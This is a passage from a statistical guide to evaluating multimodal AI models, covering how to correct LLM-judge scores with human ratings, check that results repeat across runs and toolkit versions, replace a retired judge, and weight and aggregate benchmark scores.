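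Arawjo's Python package, evalstats, applies PPI to common statistical tests. The simulations behind it suggest two rules of thumb. A judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6 and makes each human rating worth about 1.5 ratings without the judge. It isn't worth using if ρ² is below 0.2, or kappa below about 0.4. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human ratings for each condition, which here means each configuration in each family, and evalstats doesn't report a corrected result with fewer than 15.

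These thresholds rule out some judges in current use. For example, the values of pi that Patel and colleagues measured suggest a ρ² of about 0.2 at best, although their test probably understated how well the judge could do. A judge that just meets the 90% pass mark for both sensitivity and specificity has a ρ² of 0.60 on a model that is right 70% of the time, which makes each human rating worth 2.5 ratings used without the judge.

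The gain is smaller for better models. If the same judge scores a model that is right 90% of the time, ρ² falls to 0.39 and the gain to 1.6. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no method of removing its bias can more than double the value of the human ratings. Intuitively, marking every answer "correct" for the model that is right 90% of the time would already agree with people 90% of the time, so a judge with 90% agreement does no better than a rule that ignores the answers. In their experiments on two text benchmarks, gains above two were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

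This is a serious limitation for a campaign that tests the newest models, especially if the judge has to work out the right answer itself. If the judge uses its own answers as the key, and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does plus some that the judge gets wrong, each extra correct answer counts against the model, so the best model receives the lowest score. Giving the judge a human-written answer key avoids this.

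A bad judge can make the estimate less precise. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) combined a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, with human ratings of about 10% of the items in two sets of text responses. On one set, the judge's raw probabilities raised the effective sample size by 2%. On the other, which compared answers to coding questions, they cut it by 40%, so 100 human ratings gave only as much precision as 60 would have without the judge. Standard ways of recalibrating the judge's probabilities turned that loss into gains of 9% to 26%, and their own method, which adjusts the judge's internal activity, gained 38% to 39%.

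In theory, tuned PPI with the best weight is never worse than human ratings alone, because that weight falls to zero when the judge is useless. Part of the 40% loss probably arises because Lyu and colleagues' estimator selects each item for human rating separately, so the number of ratings varies, but it divides by the expected number instead of the actual one. The bad judge wasted human effort, but the 95% intervals still contained the true value about 95% of the time.

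### Adding more judges

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much a panel of them can raise ρ². In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label three sets of sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset with many human labels for each item. The panel's mix of labels came about as close to the human mix as the labels of 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would have on the three sets. When the judges were scored against a single correct answer, their errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to only about two independent votes.

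The reason is the same as for several questions about one video. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, then k judges are worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.48, 32 judges are worth about two, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.1. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would bring their panels to between 2.4 and 4.0 people at most.

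Changing the members of a panel helps more than enlarging it. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two in each. Their measure of panel diversity rose by 25% to 56%, and accuracy rose slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, even though the judges they removed were among the six most accurate and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. About three judges that make different mistakes are therefore a better use of money than 32 similar judges. These tests used only text, so a team should measure the correlation between its judges' errors on its own images and videos.

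### Deciding how many instances people should rate

Kim treats combining human and automatic ratings as two-stage sampling. The judge first rates all N instances, then people rate a subsample drawn with probabilities the team has set. Because the team knows those probabilities, the corrected average remains valid even if the judge predicts human ratings badly.

The team begins with n*, the number of human ratings it would need without a judge. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives the number it needs with one:

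m = (1 − ρ²)/(1/n* − ρ²/N)

If n* is 200, ρ² is 0.70 and the judge rates 2,000 instances, people need to rate only 65. If the judge rates 400, people need to rate 93. The number of human ratings needed never falls below n* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, however many instances the judge rates. Extra judge ratings therefore help very little once the judge has rated ten times n* instances, and further improvement requires a better judge or more human ratings.

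When the judge is better on some kinds of instance than others, people should rate more of the kinds it judges less well. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 instances, where ρ² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes at least 94 ratings, with 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. Rating 150 in the first group and 45 in the second is equally precise but takes 195. By the same formula, rating both groups at the same rate would take about 101, only seven more than the best split. Kim found a saving of at most 12.9% when the judge's quality differed greatly between groups, and about 2% when the difference was moderate. An equal rate is a good default if the team only wants one overall average.

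The invented campaign also wants a score for every family, so it needs enough ratings in each one. An equal split of its 7,200 human-rated instances would give each configuration 60 in every family, but the counting and text-reading families use exact matching and need only about 200 checks each. That leaves 6,800 instances for the other four families, or 340 per configuration. To give these families about the same precision, the team should divide the 340 in proportion to 1 − ρ². With invented values of ρ² from a pilot, the split would be:

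| Family | ρ² in the pilot | Human-rated instances per configuration | Effective sample size | 95% interval at 70% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in videos | 0.6 | 62 | 148 | ±7.4 points |
| Questions about sounds | 0.6 | 62 | 148 | ±7.4 points |
| Generated images | 0.4 | 93 | 150 | ±7.3 points |
| Generated videos | 0.2 | 123 | 151 | ±7.3 points |

This margin is usefully narrower than the ±11.6 points from 60 human ratings alone, but it is still far too wide to rank close competitors.

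The whole procedure would be:

1. Estimate ρ² for each family, overall and for groups of configurations, from the 400 outputs per family that people label when choosing the judge.
2. Where ρ² is below 0.2, improve the judge or rely on human ratings alone.
3. Set the precision needed in each family, calculate the number of ratings, and give every configuration at least 30.
4. Fix the judge's version and instructions before drawing the sample. If the team adjusts the judge after seeing where it disagrees with these ratings, the correction will underestimate its errors.
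5. Draw items at random, and have people rate every configuration's answer to the same items, using one randomly chosen repeat. In the video family, draw the videos at random first and then one question from each.
6. Record every instance's chance of selection, so that the analysis can weight the ratings correctly.
7. Calculate the tuned PPI score for each configuration, with its interval and effective sample size.

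Using the same items for every configuration allows paired comparisons. For each pair, the team corrects the judge's average difference over all items with the human differences on the shared items. This removes any error the judge makes equally on both models. In the image-generation family, if the models differ on 20% of items and ρ² for the differences is 0.4, 93 shared items are enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. Detecting 2 points would take at least 2,340 shared items (3,900 × 0.6), more than the family contains. The campaign can therefore meet its 2-point target only with scores that come mostly from exact matching.

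Pilot figures are uncertain. If ρ² in the video family were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the 62 ratings would be worth about 101 instead of 148, and the interval would widen to ±8.9 points. The team can reserve some of the budget and draw a second random sample where the first shows that the judge is worse than expected. The rule for doing so should be in the registered plan and depend on the judge's quality, not on which model is ahead.

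If the judge agrees with people on all 30 answers in a small sample, PPI treats the judge as perfect and doesn't account for uncertainty about its errors. Arawjo suggests adding two invented answers to the human-rated set, one that the judge wrongly accepts and one that it wrongly rejects, and disclosing this in the report. The evalstats package does not yet do this automatically. Its main comparison function also can't combine the correction with repeated runs, so the team running the invented campaign would have to write its own code or analyse one repeat at a time.

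### Small groups and unusual samples

Teams often want scores for small groups within a family, such as images of crowds, where each configuration may have only ten human ratings. Kawano and colleagues improve such estimates by moving each corrected score towards the value that the other groups would predict. The weight on the group's own score is

σ²/(σ² + d)

where σ² is the variance of the true group scores around their predicted values and d is the squared standard error of the group's own score. Suppose a group has a corrected score of 60% with a standard error of 5 points, the predicted value is 70%, and true scores typically differ from the prediction by 5 points. The weight is then 0.5 and the smoothed score is 65%.

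Kawano and colleagues tested this smoothing on a language-model benchmark and on the rated conversations, where they knew every true score. It made the estimates more accurate, and the 95% intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time. Smoothing suits a breakdown by type of question better than a ranking of models, because it moves an unusually good model towards the average. A team that uses smoothing should also report the unsmoothed scores.

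Some methods choose the human-rated instances deliberately instead of at random. *Metric Match* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with several other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. On 15 text datasets, its estimates of the judge's agreement with people had 18.7% less error than those from an ordinary random subset. The method can reduce the number of human labels a team needs to decide whether a judge is good enough. However, its estimate isn't guaranteed to be unbiased, and it is designed to measure agreement, not the tested model's score. The human ratings used to correct the final scores should still come from a sample with known selection probabilities.

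## Checking that results repeat

A confidence interval allows for chance in the choice of items and human ratings. A score can also change because the model answers differently, the judge marks differently, or someone updates the software between runs. A team that reruns everything and compares the totals can't tell these causes apart, so each one needs its own test:

| Question | Test | Measure |
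|---|---|---|
| Does the model answer alike on a second attempt? | Send it the same items again, with the cache off | Share of items answered alike on every repeat |
| Does the judge score the same answer alike? | Send it stored answers again | Share of marks that change, or the intraclass correlation for grades |
| Do different judges rank the models alike? | Give every judge the same stored answers | Rank correlation and number of pairs that swap places |
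| Does a later run match an earlier one? | Rerun a fixed set of control items | Changed marks, compared with the number on a same-day rerun |

### Repeated answers from one model

LMMs-Eval can calculate three measures when a model answers each item more than once. Mean accuracy is the average score over all items and repeats. Majority-vote accuracy is the score the model would get if only its most common answer to each item counted. The consistency rate is the share of items to which the model gives the same answer on every repeat.

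Suppose two models both have a mean accuracy of 70%. The steady model always gets the same 70% of items right and always gives the same wrong answers to the rest. The erratic model has a 70% chance of being right on every item, each time it tries:

| Measure over three repeats | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Right at least twice (majority vote) | 70% | 78.4% |
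| Right at least once | 70% | 97.3% |
| Right every time | 70% | 34.3% |
| Same mark every time | 100% | 37.0% |

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that developers can work on a fixed set of failures and users can avoid them, but nobody can plan around failures that change from run to run. The Princeton researchers run each task five times and want evaluators to publish the variance for each task. In their tests of 14 models as agents, accuracy had risen steadily while overall reliability had improved only slightly.

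*VIALS-AA* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives models 161 tasks about scientific images, such as estimating the weight of a protein from its position on a gel, and runs each task three times. The score is the share of tasks a model gets right all three times, so it reflects consistency and is not the model's mean accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 64% (103 tasks), and GPT-6 Astra solved 101 tasks on every attempt. The margin of error on the 64% is about ±7 points, so Gemini's two-task lead is very weak evidence that it is the better model.

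GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but Astra solved 63% every time and Kimi only 45%. Astra therefore had mixed results on about 12% of the tasks and Kimi on about 30%. A mixed task has one or two correct answers out of three, so Astra's mean accuracy is between 67% and 71% and Kimi's is between about 55% and 65%. Astra would also lead on mean accuracy, but by less than the 18 points in the published scores.

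The all-correct share falls as the number of repeats rises. A model with a 90% chance of getting each task right would score 73% with three repeats and 59% with five, so scores are comparable only when they use the same number of repeats. Mean accuracy doesn't have this problem and is the better main score for the invented campaign. The all-correct share is a useful second figure for work where nobody will check the answers.

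When items are marked right or wrong, three repeats give the same mark on a share of items equal to 1 − 3I, where I is the variance between attempts at the same item. LMMs-Eval's documentation gives an example of two models with 80% accuracy and variances of 0.05 and 0.15. The first would get the same mark in all three repeats on 85% of items and the second on 55%.

The consistency rate compares answers rather than their marks. A model that counts six, seven and then eight herons when there are nine gets the same mark each time, but its answers are inconsistent and have no majority. The plan needs a rule for questions with no majority answer, such as counting them as wrong in the majority vote. With written answers, a judge has to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing. Generated images and videos differ on every attempt, so the team should compare their marks instead.

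Comparing stability across models can also reveal faulty items. LMMs-Eval's developers suggest that an item may be ambiguous if every model is unstable on it, while instability in only one model points to a weakness in that model. They interpret a stable wrong answer as a sign that the model is confidently mistaken, but the answer key could also be wrong.

### Repeated scores from one judge

When a judge marks the answers, some of a model's apparent instability may come from the judge. Rescoring the same stored answers shows how much the judge's marking varies, because the answers stay fixed.

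Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MMDeepResearch-Bench*, test systems that write research reports with citations and images. They took reports by two models and had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each report five times, for 525 scorings in all. The intraclass correlation, here the share of variance that comes from differences between reports and not from rescoring, varied enormously between parts of the score:

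| Part of the score | Reports by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reports by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | 0.295 | 0.153 |
| Support from cited sources | 0.884 | 0.702 |
| Accuracy about the images supplied with the task | 0.273 | 0.506 |
| Match between the report's text and its own images | 0.970 | 0.983 |
| Overall | 0.709 | 0.614 |

The judge grades each report's accuracy about the supplied images from 0 to 10, and a grade of 6 or higher is a pass, so a small change in a grade near 6 can change the verdict. Two scorings of the same Gemini report gave different verdicts 27% of the time.

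*ViDR* (Shi, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found much steadier scores on a similar task. GPT-5.2 scored each report three times on five qualities, from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Depending on the quality, the three scores stayed within half a point of each other for 95.8% to 100% of reports.

The two results measure different things, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Half a point is a generous tolerance when reports are close in quality. In *ViDR*, average coherence scores ran from 3.50 for the worst system to 4.00 for the best, so a judge could stay within the tolerance and still rank the systems in any order. For the use of figures from original sources, the rules give the minimum score of 1 to any report without traceable figures. Most systems therefore scored almost exactly 1, which is easy for a judge to repeat.

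An intraclass correlation can be low simply because the reports are alike. For the Gemini reports, repeated scores varied by 16% of their average for writing quality and by 21% for citations, yet the correlation was far higher for citations, probably because the reports differed more in their citations than in their writing. A team should publish the typical change in points between repeated scores alongside the correlation.

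Inconsistent marking affects an average less than it affects individual results. If a judge changes 10% of its marks when it rescores 2,000 answers, the average will usually move by less than 1.4 points. The same judge would be a poor choice for deciding whether a particular video passes.

### Repeatable errors

Setting a judge model's temperature to zero can make its scores more repeatable without making them more accurate. For example, a judge that always misses a sixth finger in an image will give the same wrong score every time.

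Shi and colleagues tested for this by showing three people the judge's scores and reasons. The people considered 6.9% of the scores unreasonable and another 24.0% only partly reasonable. They considered 10.4% of the scores for the use of source figures unreasonable, although repeated scores for this quality had an average range of only 0.12 points.

The judge's instructions can also contain the error. In Huang and colleagues' test of accuracy about the supplied images, the judge receives a written description instead of the images. If the person who wrote the description misread a number on a chart, the judge will penalise every report that gives the correct number, however many times it scores them. Only a comparison with human ratings based on the original material would reveal the mistake.

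### When agreement with people changes

Agreement with people can itself change from one run to the next. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowVis*, published in November, test whether image generators get facts right, such as how a convex lens bends light. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answers a checklist of questions about each image, and the image passes only if it meets every requirement. Yu and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 480 images, then ran it again with the same settings:

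| | First run | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on single questions | 94.5% | 91.7% |
| Kappa on single questions | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Agreement on whole images | 88.1% | 83.5% |
| Kappa on whole images | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The judge agreed with people on 423 whole images the first time and 401 the second. If random variation were the only cause, gains and losses in agreement should roughly cancel. A net loss of 22 would be surprising unless the judge had changed its verdict on at least about 126 images, over a quarter of the total.

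Yu and colleagues do not establish the cause. The provider may have changed the preview model between runs. The first result may also have been lucky, since the team refined the judge's instructions on half of these images and could have settled on a version after an unusually good run. Either way, a judge's kappa can vary between runs. When choosing a judge, the invented campaign should score its human-rated sample three times and report the range of kappas. To correct the final scores, it should use the judge's verdicts from the full run, because those verdicts produced the scores.

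Yu and colleagues ranked ten image generators on 240 prompts, and the ranking mostly held in a rerun. Nano Banana 2 stayed first and Seedream 5.0 Lite stayed second. Qwen Image 2.0 rose from fifth to third, displacing Recraft V4, and no model moved more than two places. The rank correlation between the two runs was 0.927, and four of the 45 pairs of models swapped order. With 240 images per model, the interval around a score can be as wide as ±6 points, so some of the pairs that swapped may have been practically tied in the first run.

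### Rankings from different judges

Yu and colleagues also had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 judge the images. Both kept the original top three in order, and each had a rank correlation of 0.939 with the original ranking. Rerunning the original judge gave a ranking slightly further from the original, so differences between judges are not always larger than differences between runs of one judge. A team needs to rerun the same judge to tell whether a difference comes from changing the judge or from the judge's own variation.

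Huang and colleagues gave three judges the same 120 reports by six systems. All three ranked the same system first, but the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.714 to 0.943. The two judges with a correlation of 0.714 ordered four of the 15 pairs of systems differently.

Two judge models can give similar total scores but disagree widely on the component scores. When Huang and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5.2 as the judge of another fixed set of reports, the average total moved from 36.8 to 37.1. Scores for writing quality fell by 16 points, those for accuracy about the supplied images fell by 12 and those for support from citations rose by 11. These changes canceled under the weights used, but with different weights the total would have moved much more.

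Claims that a ranking is stable are worth checking against the published scores. In *Agent-X*, Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues (2025) used two judges, GPT-4o and Qwen-14B, to score models on ten measures of how well they use tools to answer questions about images and videos. They report that no pair of models changes order between judges on more than one measure. Their tables contradict this, because GPT-4o beats o4-mini on seven measures when GPT-4o is the judge but loses on all ten when Qwen-14B is.

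On one of these measures, whether the model refers correctly to what is in the picture, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.60 to 0.46 while o4-mini's rose from 0.42 to 0.63. GPT-4o may have favoured its own answers, but two judges are too few to show which was biased. The top three models for correct final answers still kept their order.

### Changes over time

Providers retire the models that evaluators use as judges. When LMMs-Eval's developers checked in February 2026, OpenAI had shut down several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including two early vision models, and had scheduled more shutdowns for March and September. Many of the toolkit's tasks name an OpenAI model as the default judge. The developers leave the old names in place because a new default would silently change the scoring of established benchmarks, so users have to choose a replacement themselves.

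Toolkit upgrades can also move scores. For version 0.4, LMMs-Eval published scores for the same models before and after the upgrade. These are some of the results for Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, run with the toolkit's own code for the model and with vLLM, a program for running models faster:

| Benchmark | Own code, 0.3 | Own code, 0.4 | vLLM, 0.3 | vLLM, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 78.66 | 78.89 | 79.05 | 78.95 |
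| MathVerse | 36.22 | 33.43 | 30.28 | 31.78 |
| MiaBench | 77.98 | 80.85 | 53.83 | 55.15 |

Scores on MathVerse and MiaBench changed by nearly 3 points between toolkit versions, although the developers describe most of the differences between versions as minimal. These changes are larger than the 2 points the invented campaign is meant to detect. The choice of program had a much larger effect on MiaBench, where the same model scored about 25 points lower with vLLM. A team should therefore keep both the toolkit version and the program fixed for the whole campaign.

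For another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, seven of 13 scores were identical in the two versions, and the other six differed by up to 1.4 points. Four of those six come from maths benchmarks that use an AI judge, so variation in the judge's scoring may explain some of the differences.

A change to a model service is the hardest case, because the provider may not announce it. Huang and colleagues could record the model names, access platforms and test dates for their 28 systems, but not the exact versions the providers were running. Other researchers can rescore the stored reports, but they can't be sure of generating new ones with the same versions.

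### Replacing a judge

A bridging test has the old judge and the new one score the same stored answers. The team should run it as soon as a provider announces a shutdown, while both judges are still available:

1. Take the stored answers that people have already rated.
2. Have the old judge score them again, to measure how much it varies by itself.
3. Have the new judge score them with the same instructions.
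4. Compare the two judges' marks, overall and for each configuration.
5. Use the human ratings to find out which judge is right where they differ.

In the invented campaign, people rated 1,860 generated images, 93 from each configuration. Suppose the old judge accepts 1,302 of them, or 70.0%. When it scores them again, it changes 5% of its marks, but the total hardly changes. The new judge is stricter. It rejects 150 images that the old one accepted and accepts 75 that the old one rejected, so its total is 1,227, or 66.0%. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval for the 4-point drop runs from about 2.5 to 5.6 points.

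The new judge may also be better. If people had marked 110 of the 150 newly rejected images as wrong and 50 of the 75 newly accepted ones as correct, the new judge would be right in 160 of the 225 disagreements.

The team should rescore all the stored answers with the new judge and recalculate the corrections from the human ratings. Subtracting 4 points from every old score would be a mistake, because the new judge may be stricter on some models than on others. With 93 images per configuration, the test would miss most differences smaller than about 7 points. If the old judge is no longer available, the team can still compare the new judge with the old one's stored marks, but it can't find out how much the old judge varied.

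### Control items and when to rerun

Control items are a fixed set that the team reruns on a schedule to detect changes during the campaign. Huang and colleagues plan this kind of regression check for future versions of their benchmark. The invented campaign needs one set for the models and another for the judge.

To check the models, the team picks 200 items at random and sends them to every configuration three times on the first day, with the cache off. These runs show how often marks normally change. The team sends the same items again every week, after any announced update, and on the last day. Choosing only items that a model happened to get right on the first day would be a mistake, because its score on them would tend to fall even if nothing had changed.

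To check that the judge's scores repeat, the team rescores 2,000 stored answers on the same schedule. This set can be larger because the models don't have to generate new answers. Huang and colleagues' scoring method takes about 35 model calls and costs $0.36 per report, so scoring 2,000 reports would cost $720. A judge that needs only one call per answer should cost much less.

There is no standard threshold for a rerun, but the normal rate of change provides a reasonable one. Suppose a configuration's marks normally change on 10% of items and the judge's marks on 5% of stored answers. A limit of three standard deviations then gives:

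| Check | Normal result | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items sent to one configuration | 12 to 28 changed marks | More than 33 marks change |
| 2,000 stored answers sent to the judge | Total within 1.0 point of the first | Total moves by more than 1.5 points |
| One configuration's rerun of a whole family of 2,000 items | Score within 1.4 points of the first | Score moves by more than 2.1 points |

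The limits are wider than the usual 95% range because there are so many checks. Twenty configurations tested weekly for four weeks make 80 checks, and a limit of 28 changed marks would cause about two false alarms. A limit of 33 would probably cause none.

The model check detects only large changes. Normal variation can move the score on 200 items by more than 4 points, and detecting a 2-point drift would take about 2,000 items. The judge check is more sensitive and would detect a 2-point shift about 84% of the time.

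When a check exceeds its limit, the team should repeat it the next day. If it exceeds the limit again, the team should rescore the first day's stored answers to see whether the judge has changed, then compare software versions and settings, and only then consider whether the provider has changed the model. If the judge has changed, the team should rescore all the stored answers with one version of it. If the software or the model has changed, the team should regenerate every answer collected since the last normal check. If the provider no longer offers the original model, the team should treat the new version as a separate configuration and collect a full set of answers from it.

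These rules belong in the registered plan, and they should apply equally to every configuration.

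## Adding up results across items, families and models

After the checks, the invented campaign has 720,000 scores. To tell readers which model is best, the team has to combine repeats into a score for each item, items into a score for each family, and families into an overall score. The rule it chooses at each step can change which model ranks first, even though the models' answers stay the same.

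### From answers to family scores

An item with three repeats might get the marks 1, 0 and 1. Its score is 0.67 if the team averages the repeats, 1 if any success counts, and 0 if all three must succeed. The average is the best main score because extra repeats do not tend to raise or lower it. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) treats it as an estimate of the model's chance of answering that item correctly. Counting any success suits tasks where a person picks the best of several attempts, such as choosing one picture from a batch.

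The team should average within each item before averaging across items. If a service often failed on the longest videos, a model might have one answer for each of those and three for every other item. Pooling all its answers would then give each of the longest videos a third as much weight as each other item.

A similar choice arises when videos have different numbers of questions. If every question has equal weight, a video with 30 questions counts 30 times as much as a video with one, whereas the two count the same if every video has equal weight. The invented video family has ten questions on every video, so both rules give the same result.

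### Equal weight for items or for families

A micro average gives every item equal weight, and a macro average gives every family equal weight. They can disagree when families differ in size:

| | Family of 10,000 items | Family of 500 items | Micro average | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 78.6% | 65% |
| Model B | 78% | 70% | 77.6% | 74% |

Model A leads model B by 2 points in the large family and trails by 20 in the small one. The small family has 4.8% of the weight in the micro average and 50% in the macro average, so A leads on the micro average and B leads on the macro average. The models tie when the small family's weight is 1/11 (about 9.1%), and B leads at any higher weight.

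If the models differ in correctness on 20% of the large family's items and 30% of the small family's, a paired comparison gives 95% intervals of 0.1 to 1.8 points for A's micro lead and 6.7 to 11.3 points for B's macro lead, so both leads are statistically significant. Collecting more items would not resolve the disagreement, because the micro and macro averages measure different things.

An average over all items weights each family by its number of items. That number often reflects how easy the items were to collect, which is a poor reason to give a family 95% of the weight. A macro average weights all families equally, so it depends on how the team divides items into families. If the team split counting into "people" and "objects", counting would enter the average twice.

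Some evaluators limit the size of each part instead. *HELM Arabic* (2025), a text leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, used at most 1,000 randomly chosen items from each subset to reduce imbalances. In the example above, the same limit would leave 1,000 and 500 items, and B would lead the micro average by 75.3% to 70.0%. A limit saves money but changes the weights. A team that has already paid for all 10,000 answers is better off keeping them and setting the weights directly.

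The invented campaign has 2,000 items in each family, so its micro and macro averages agree. The team must still choose how to weight the families, because four of the six test understanding and two test generation. Weighting every family equally gives understanding two-thirds of the total. Weighting understanding and generation equally would make each generation family count twice as much as each understanding family. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Stanford's HELM project, expresses doubt that any single way of aggregating scores could suit all values and circumstances. The team should therefore register one set of weights, with reasons, and test some alternatives. A model that leads in every family leads overall whatever the weights are. If the top model doesn't lead in every family, the team can calculate how much the weights would have to change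 for it to lose first place.

### A ranking that moved with the weights

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in 48,540 text conversations with simulated users. A judge model checked for 809 behaviours drawn from 26 benchmarks. Models should show 460 of these, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and avoid the other 349, such as excessive flattery.

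The main scores give every conversation equal weight. Two benchmarks, KORA and the Stanford Taxonomy, supply 183 of the 349 harmful behaviours and so have 52% of the weight in that score. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also calculated a version in which each benchmark counts equally. KORA and the Stanford Taxonomy then have 8% between them, and a benchmark with one harmful behaviour, tested in six conversations per model, counts as much as the Stanford Taxonomy with 109. These are the top five models' scores for avoiding harmful behaviour:

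| Model | Equal weight per conversation | Rank | Equal weight per benchmark | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% | 1 | 63.3% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% | 2 | 58.5% | 4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% | 3 | 58.6% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% | 4 | 59.3% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 5 | 55.9% | 5 |

Luna and Sonnet changed places, but the second, third and fourth models are only 0.8 points apart under equal benchmark weights and may be practically tied. Luna's distance from Terra changed more substantially, growing from 2.1 points to 4.8. For desirable behaviours, all ten models kept the same order under both weightings.

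Archiwaranguprok and colleagues then removed one benchmark at a time. Terra led Luna by 0.2 points on desirable behaviours but fell behind when they left out either KORA or the Stanford Taxonomy. Its 2.1-point lead on harmful behaviours remained whichever benchmark they removed. This check needs no new answers, and the invented campaign should run it by leaving out each family in turn.

Overall scores also hide individual strengths. GLM-5.2 came ninth of ten models on desirable behaviours overall but first on those from the Creativity Support Index, with 87 passes in 96 conversations. Someone choosing a model for creative work would learn more from that result than from the overall rank.

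### The standard error of a weighted average

If families use separate items, their errors are independent, and the standard error of a weighted average is

SE = √(w₁² × SE₁² + w₂² × SE₂² + …)

where the weights w add up to 1. For model A, the standard error is 0.40 points in the large family and 2.24 in the small one. The macro average has a standard error of

√(0.5² × 0.40² + 0.5² × 2.24²) = 1.14 points

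The small family contributes 97% of the variance. Doubling the large family to 20,000 items would lower the standard error only to 1.13 points, while adding 500 items to the small family would lower it to 0.82. The micro average has a standard error of 0.40 points because it gives the small family almost no weight.

In the invented campaign, the score estimates are least precise for the four families that rely on human ratings to correct the judge. At 70% correct, their 95% intervals are between ±7.3 and ±7.4 points, compared with about ±2.0 for counting and text reading. The macro average of all six families has an interval of about ±2.5 points, and the four judged families contribute 96% of its variance. If the team has money left, it should buy more human ratings, because more counting questions would hardly narrow this interval.

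Weights should reflect what matters to the people who will use the results. Giving more weight to the families measured most precisely would narrow the interval, but the result would then mostly describe counting and text reading, because they are easy to score.

### Mean win rate

Averages also require comparable scales. HELM's Long Context leaderboard, which Stanford CRFM published in September 2025, averages five text tests with equal weight. Its 11 models scored from 0.110 to 0.176 on summarising novels, measured by word overlap, and from 0.56 to 0.88 on answering questions about passages. Going from the worst score to the best would raise a model's average by 0.064 for question answering but only 0.013 for summarising. Llama 4 Scout scored highest on summarising but came eighth overall.

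Mean win rate avoids the problem by using only how the models rank on each test. A model's win rate on a test is the share of the other models that it beats, and its mean win rate is the average over all tests. *VHELM* (2024) used it for its overall leaderboard and to rank models within each aspect, since some of its tests measure accuracy and others use a judge's grades from 1 to 5. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes the method as a Borda count, a voting system in which each voter, in this case each test, ranks the candidates and gives each one points for every candidate ranked below it.

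The price is that a model's score depends on which other models take part. Suppose A beats B at counting and text reading, and B beats A on videos. If they are the only competitors, A leads by 0.67 to 0.33. Then models C and D join:

| | Counting | Text reading | Videos | Macro average | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 63% | 72.7% | 0.67 |
| Model B | 78% | 73% | 66% | 72.3% | 0.78 |
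| Model C | 60% | 58% | 65% | 61.0% | 0.44 |
| Model D | 55% | 50% | 64% | 56.3% | 0.11 |

C and D score below both A and B at counting and text reading, but on videos they score below B and above A. A still beats all three other models at counting and text reading, but now loses to all three on videos. B beats two of its three opponents at counting and text reading, and all three on videos. B therefore leads A by 0.78 to 0.67 in win rate, although both models' answers and macro averages are the same as before.

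The table also shows that mean win rate does not depend on the size of a lead. A's 1-point deficit to D on videos lowers its mean win rate as much as a 40-point deficit would.

Besides tolerating different scales, mean win rate is harder to rig than an ordinary average. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. For a typical model among 22 tested on MMLU's 57 subjects, the developer would need to train on 44.5 subjects under mean win rate and 16 under an ordinary average. For 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, another text benchmark, the figures were 22 tasks under mean win rate and 13 under an average. A perfect score on one dataset can raise an average a lot, but it can add only a few wins for a model that was already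 beating most of its competitors.

These calculations assume a fixed set of competitors, so they do not cover a developer who enters several weak models to take wins away from a rival, as C and D did to A. In a campaign of 20 configurations, where one developer might supply five, this is a weakness even if no developer does it deliberately.

HELM's Long Context and Arabic leaderboards rank models by mean score instead of mean win rate. The HELM software entered maintenance mode in June 2026 and is no longer under active development, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* page. The invented campaign scores most items as right or wrong, so its families have comparable scales and it has little need for mean win rate. If the campaign reports mean win rate as a secondary result, it should list every model compared and recalculate all the win rates whenever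 a model is added or removed.

### Accuracy on these items and on items like them

A score of 70% can describe how a model did on 2,000 particular questions or estimate how it would do on the wider class of questions they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The two estimates are usually close, but their uncertainty is very different.

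Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model may answer the same question differently next time. The uncertainty in generalized accuracy also includes the choice of questions, as in the standard errors used so far. With the pilot's figures of 0.16 for variance between items and 0.05 for variance between attempts, three repeats on 2,000 items give

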